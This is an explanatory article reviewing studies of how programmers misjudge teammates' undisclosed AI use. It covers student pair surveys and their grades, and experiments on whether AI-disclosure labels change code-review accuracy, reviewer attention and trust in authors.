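Students filled in a survey before the first session, before the second, and near the end. They estimated what percentage of their own and their partner's programming involved a language model. In the last two surveys, they also rated how often they and their partner used AI for ten activities, such as debugging, writing tests or producing an entire feature. Nobody logged AI use, so the partner's "actual" use is what the partner reported, and some students may have understated it.

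Students may read a percentage scale differently, so Graf and colleagues did not simply compare each guess with the partner's own figure. They calculated a score *z* for each student, which is positive if the student thinks they use more AI than their partner and negative if they think they use less. They then added the two scores:

*d* = *z*_A + *z*_B

If both partners agree about who uses more and by how much, the scores cancel and *d* is zero. If each thinks they are the heavier user, or each thinks the other is, *d* moves away from zero.

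This measures disagreement, which is not quite the same as inaccuracy. Suppose Nora reports using AI for 60 percent of her programming and guesses 30 percent for Felix, while Felix reports 10 percent and guesses 20 percent for Nora. They agree that Nora uses twice as much as Felix, so *d* is zero, yet both guesses are wrong by a factor of three. A large *d* still means that at least one guess doesn't match the partner's report.

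The share of pairs who disagreed substantially (*d* above 0.2 or below −0.2) fell from 24 percent before the first session to 14 percent near the end. Over the month, 49 percent of pairs came closer to agreement, 25 percent moved further apart and 26 percent did not change. Most of the improvement came early, and the change between the last two surveys could be due to chance.

The ratings of the ten activities test accuracy more directly. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings put the activities in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

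| Correlation between | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|
| A student's guesses and the partner's reports | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| A student's guesses and the student's own use | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The two partners' reported use | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Guesses and the partner's reports, after allowing for the student's own use and the class average | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Students mostly assumed that their partner used AI the way they did. As the partners' habits became less similar, students' guesses about their partner's AI use became less accurate overall, even though they had learned slightly more about their particular partner.

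In the second survey, students underestimated how often their partner had AI produce an entire feature, and overestimated how often their partner asked it about programming principles or used it to check an approach. These errors averaged less than a third of a point on a five-point scale, and none was significant in the third survey. Still, a partner probably understands code least when AI produced the entire feature.

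### Lower grades, but no proof of a cause

Pairs that disagreed more before the first session tended to get lower grades for the finished game (ρ = −0.20). The association was small, partly because the average grade was 96 out of 100. After adjusting for scores on an earlier programming test, pairs whose disagreement was 0.2 greater had grades about 0.9 points lower. That gap was about 3 points for pairs well below average on the test and almost zero for pairs well above average. Disagreement in the later surveys was not associated with the grade.

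Graf and colleagues also report lower grades in pairs whose view of who used more AI had reversed by the end. This result is hard to interpret because they identified reversals by the sign of *d*, which does not show who used more. If Nora and Felix first agree that she is the heavier user and later agree that he is, *d* is zero both times. When *d* is close to zero, a slightly different guess by one partner can also change its sign.

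The study was observational, and Graf and colleagues caution against reading its associations as causal. The first survey came before the grades, so the grades cannot have caused the early disagreement. But poor communication could lead two students to misjudge each other's AI use and also to build a worse game, even if the misjudgement itself did no harm. The earlier test accounts for some differences in skill, but not for differences in communication or effort. The researchers also did not measure how carefully partners checked each other's code or how they divided the work. Finding out whether the misjudgement matters would require an experiment that tells some pairs about each other's AI use and leaves others to guess.

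### What tidy code used to show

The misjudgement could plausibly cause harm. Programmers judge a partner by the structure of the partner's code, its tests and how fast it arrives, which lets them check a careful partner's work less thoroughly than a careless one's. Graf and colleagues argue that AI weakens this inference, because the same well-structured code could come from an expert or from a beginner with a language model.

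Suppose half the students in a course are strong programmers. Without AI, strong programmers hand over tidy code 80 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent of the time. Anyone who receives tidy code can then be 80 percent sure that it came from a strong programmer. If AI lets the weak programmers hand over tidy code 70 percent of the time, the probability falls to

P(strong | tidy) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53

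A teammate who doesn't know about the AI will still be 80 percent sure of the code and will check too little of it. They may also check the wrong parts if the partner's own code looks rough and the generated code looks polished. And they may give the partner the hardest remaining task because of code the partner could not have written or repaired alone.

In a model of the student study's data that Graf and colleagues offer mainly as an illustration, grades were lowest when each partner thought the other used less AI. This fits the account above, since one would expect these students to check too little. However, too few pairs disagreed strongly to conclude much about such cases.

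Undisclosed AI use also undermines the normal assumption that whoever wrote a piece of code can explain it when asked. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes practitioners' complaints that AI code arrives without the reasoning behind it and with nobody to ask. The reviewer has to work out what the code was meant to do before checking whether it does it. In Zhong, Noei and colleagues' *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31 percent of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were aimed at understanding it, compared with 17 percent of their comments on code from AI agents. Perhaps the agents' code raised fewer questions, but reviewers may also have seen little point in asking.

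### Whether a label helps people find errors

The obvious remedy is to tell teammates when AI was used, and open-source projects have begun to make rules about this. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found 92 dedicated AI policies among the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Contributors created 84 of them in 2026, and some later revisions improved the rules on disclosure.

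The best evidence that disclosure helps is *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a laboratory study with 28 students. Participants often did not recognise AI-generated code unless somebody told them. Those who knew checked and repaired it better. They also searched more and found the work more demanding, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which notes that the study used only short code fragments.

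A much larger experiment found no such benefit. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision that was correct or incorrect and carried a human or AI label. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often they accepted incorrect revisions or rejected correct ones. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, regardless of the label.

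An eye-tracking study suggests why labelling AI-generated work might not be enough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners four files of human-written code and falsely labelled some passages as AI-generated. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it. The label made participants look at the code for longer. For one 25-line passage, the increase was about 15 seconds, or 60 percent. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly, though many participants said they had.

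Twelve of the 32 also looked for different kinds of mistake. Those who distrusted AI focused on logical errors, while those who trusted it more looked for problems with style and consistency. A label could therefore draw a trusting reviewer's attention away from a logical error. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure whether people found them.

### Whether a label lowers trust in the author

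Disclosing AI use may lower other people's opinion of a person's work. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports that 1,026 engineers rated the author of identical code 9 percent less competent on average when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that the researchers suggested removing the "AI-assisted" label. This would protect authors, but their teammates would have to guess whether they had used AI.

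The penalty may depend on how familiar reviewers are with AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four short pieces of code each. A sentence in the accompanying message stated whether the author had used AI. This statement had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. However, some may have overlooked the sentence, and the researchers did not check whether each person noticed it.

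Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs. Reviewers left about as many comments with the AI label as without it, but Butler and colleagues do not report how many of the bugs the reviewers found. The experiment therefore shows that disclosing AI use need not harm an author's reputation, but not whether it helps reviewers catch mistakes.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 44 percent said they would withhold approval from an AI-authored change if doubts remained, compared with 19 percent for a human-authored one. Respondents answered the question about human authors first, on the same page, which may have exaggerated the contrast. People can also believe they are reading more carefully when they are only reading for longer, as the eye-tracking participants did.

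Studies of actual code reviews have mixed results on whether people check AI-generated code more closely. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers took more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code, which could mean that they scrutinized it more closely or that it had more problems to fix. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI research projects reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights changes by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

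### Judging the work regardless of its author

One might object that a good reviewer should not need to know how much AI a teammate used, because code is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and information about the author only prejudices the reviewer. The Microsoft experiment gives this objection some support. Engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a principal engineer rather than a junior one.

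At Google, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) withheld authors' names in 5,217 code reviews by 300 engineers (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). Google's *Using research to make code review more equitable* reports that review times and quality appeared consistent with and without names. But reviewers could often guess the author, so many of these reviews were not really anonymous. The stronger student pairs also fit the objection. Their disagreements about AI use had almost no association with their grades, perhaps because they could judge the code for themselves.

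The objection is strongest when the reviewer has time to check everything. Khojah and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. At that pace, a 600-line change would take 78 minutes, and a reviewer with half an hour could read about 230 lines. She has to choose which lines to read, and will have to do so more often as more code arrives for review.

Suppose the change contains eight faults, six in 200 lines that a model generated and the partner barely read, and two in 400 lines that the partner wrote by hand. If the reviewer picks her 230 lines at random, she will read about three of the faults. If she starts with the generated code, she will read about six. If she trusts the polished generated code and spends her time on the partner's rougher work, she will read only about one. Starting with the generated code helps only if that code is less reliable than the partner's.

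Even a reviewer who reads everything can miss a mistake. In the shop example, a retry limit of five looked correct in the code because the mistake was in the settings file the agent had read. A reviewer who knew an agent had chosen the number would at least have a reason to ask where it came from.

A note that AI was used somewhere in a change would not help a reviewer choose which lines to read, and it adds little information on a team where almost everybody uses AI. She would learn more if the note listed which parts a model generated and what the author asked for and has checked. Graf and colleagues suggest that student teams could share their prompt histories or annotate AI-supported work, but they have not tested whether this would improve coordination.

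The labels in the eye-tracking study included the supposed prompt, and 14 of the 32 practitioners used it. Some treated it as documentation, and others compared the code with it to see whether the model had produced what the author wanted. A reviewer can catch a model's misreading of the request this way, but she will notice that the request itself was wrong only if she and her partner have already agreed on what the code should do.
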